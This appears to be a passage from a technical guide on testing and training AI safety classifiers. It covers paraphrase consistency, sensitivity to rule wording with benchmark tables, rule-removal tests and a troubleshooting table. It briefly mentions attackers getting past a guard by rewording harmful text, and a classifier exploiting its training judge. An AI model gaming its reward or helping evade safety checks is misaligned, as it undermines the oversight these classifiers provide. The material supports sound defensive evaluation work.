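Pinneri and Louizos suggest temperature scaling as a way to reduce flips with less compute, because it cut ShieldGemma's flip rate on uncertain answers from 50% to 3%. Temperature scaling doesn't change labels at a threshold of 0.5, so the rate must have fallen because answers moved into or out of the uncertain group.

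A developer can make this test more reliable by using about 100 texts, each paraphrased two or three times and checked by a person. The texts should include harmful ones, and the developer should count label changes from "harmful" to "safe" separately, because an attacker could exploit them by trying several wordings.

### Rewording and changing the rules

Many guards take their safety rules as part of the input, so the wording of the rules can affect the label too. In *Reliable to Expressive* (2026), Lim, Choi and Kim kept 520 prompt-reply pairs about finance fixed and changed only the rules, leaving the correct labels the same. One version, in the style of the benchmark HarmBench, has the guard check whether the reply carries out a harmful behaviour. Another, in the style of ShieldGemma, has it check whether the reply violates a stated rule. The third has it check whether the reply helps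 an attacker commit a financial crime.

The last three rows show Gemma-3-12B models that Lim and colleagues trained with SFT. The range is a model's highest accuracy minus its lowest, in percentage points.

| Model | HarmBench style | ShieldGemma style | Finance rules | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 75.00 | 59.62 | 84.23 | 24.61 |
| GuardReasoner, 3 billion | 65.19 | 87.31 | 63.65 | 23.66 |
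| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.96 | 92.23 | 92.31 | 1.35 |
| Gemma-3-12B, untrained | 91.35 | 85.19 | 85.96 | 6.16 |
| Trained on fixed rules | 93.16 | 91.72 | 92.37 | 1.44 |
| Trained on fixed and generated rules, mixed | 92.84 | 89.84 | 89.24 | 3.60 |
| Trained on fixed rules, then more generated ones | 94.23 | 94.12 | 94.88 | 0.76 |

Llama Guard 3's accuracy and recall imply that it flagged about 22% of the safe items under the HarmBench wording and about three-quarters under the ShieldGemma wording. A developer who compared it with another guard under only one wording could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

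About 28,000 examples came with the fixed rules. For another 27,000, GPT-4.1 received the prompt, the reply and the correct label, and wrote rules that would justify the label. Lim and colleagues discarded rules that did not lead a judge to the same label. Mixing fixed and generated rules from the start made the classifier worse under all three wordings. The staged version used only fixed rules for two passes, then raised the share of generated rules from 10% in the third pass to 80% by the tenth.

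Lim and colleagues attribute the result to noise in the generated rules, which they say a model can tolerate better once it has learned the basic task. But rules written to justify a known label may also give it away, for instance by being more specific when the reply is unsafe, and a classifier could learn that cue instead of applying the rules. Generated rules also appeared in about 36% of the staged model's training examples, compared with 49% in an even pass over the mixed data. Training a model with generated rules in a constant 36% of its examples would show whether the order matters.

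The improvement in range is also tiny. On 520 items, 0.76 points is about four items and 1.44 points is seven or eight. The main results also come from only one training run. The rise in average accuracy from 92.42% to 94.41%, or about ten items, is somewhat better evidence. The staged model's recall still varied by 2.86 points between wordings, so its balance between missed harm and false alarms shifted more than its accuracy did.

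A classifier that ignored its rules would have a range of zero on this test, because the correct labels never change. A small range therefore does not prove that a classifier follows its rules. The developer also needs cases in which changing the rules changes the correct label.

*LPG* (2026) takes items that violate a rule, removes only that rule, and checks whether the model now outputs "safe". Qwen3-4B did so in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B did so in only 36%, despite its training on supplied rules. It had apparently learned what violations usually look like and kept flagging them after the rule was removed. A model that labels nearly everything safe would also score well, so the test should count only items the model flagged when the rule was present.

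The most promising remedy seems to be training on the same content with different rules and different labels. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by pairing each of 265 images with more than seven sets of rules on average. It found that matched pairs, in which one set of rules allows the image and another blocks it, were essential for stable results. Shieldstral's training data applies much the same idea to text. Rules that refer to each other are harder, and *SafePyramid* (2026) tests them separately from single rules and unfamiliar contexts.

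Most of this is unnecessary for an application whose rules never change. For other applications, Ponak and colleagues treat how easily the rules can be changed as a criterion for choosing a model, alongside accuracy, cost and speed.

### From symptom to cause

Reading 50 to 100 errors is usually the best way to begin, because several of the causes below produce the same drop in F1. The labels and the threshold are worth checking first, since correcting either takes much less work than another round of training.

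| Symptom | Likely cause | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People often agree with the classifier's "errors" | Wrong or disputed labels | Two people relabel a sample without seeing earlier answers | Correct the labels and leave disputed prompts out of DPO pairs |
| F1 is high on public benchmarks and low on new text | Test items in the training data, or too few sources | Search for copies and paraphrases, then test on newly written prompts | Remove the overlap and add other sources |
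| F1 is near zero on one benchmark | The benchmark covers harms outside the safety rules | Compare the missed items with the rules | Use a suitable benchmark, or add the category and retrain |
| Harmless prompts with alarming words get flagged | Too few benign look-alikes, or too much SFT | Measure the false positive rate at each checkpoint | Add look-alikes, stop earlier, or try GRPO with an intent reward |
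| The intent repeats the prompt's cover story | SFT rewarded copying from the prompt | Compare intents with human ones on missed prompts | Build DPO pairs from these errors |
| The intent is right but the label is wrong | The label depends on the prompt's wording | Insert a different intent and generate the label again | Add similar prompts with the opposite label, or try DPO or GRPO |
| DPO loss falls but the generated labels do not improve | The model learned differences in style or length, or the chosen answers lost probability | Track the chosen answers' log-probability and compare the answers without their prompts | Match length and style, and add an SFT term |
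| GRPO reward stays near zero | The starting model uses another output format | Count how many sampled outputs the scoring program can read | Run a short round of SFT in the new format |
| GRPO reward rises but test results do not | The classifier exploits the judge, or the prompts are too familiar | Have people grade highly rewarded outputs | Tighten the reward and add new prompts |
| Test F1 is good but users see many false alarms | The threshold suits a test set rich in harmful prompts | Measure the false positive rate on the application's safe traffic | Set the threshold again on that traffic |
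| Wrong answers score close to 0 or 1 | Rationales or long training made the scores extreme | Plot the scores of errors and correct answers separately | Score without a rationale, average both scores, or train for calibration |
| Paraphrases get different labels | The classifier relies on particular words | Test with paraphrases that a person has checked | Train for consistent scores, then recheck accuracy |
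| The label stays "harmful" after the violated rule is removed | The classifier memorised its training rules | Remove one rule at a time from items it flags | Train on the same text with different rules and labels |
| An improvement disappears when training is repeated | The developer picked a lucky run | Train several models with different random seeds | Report the average, and choose runs on data unrelated to the tests |
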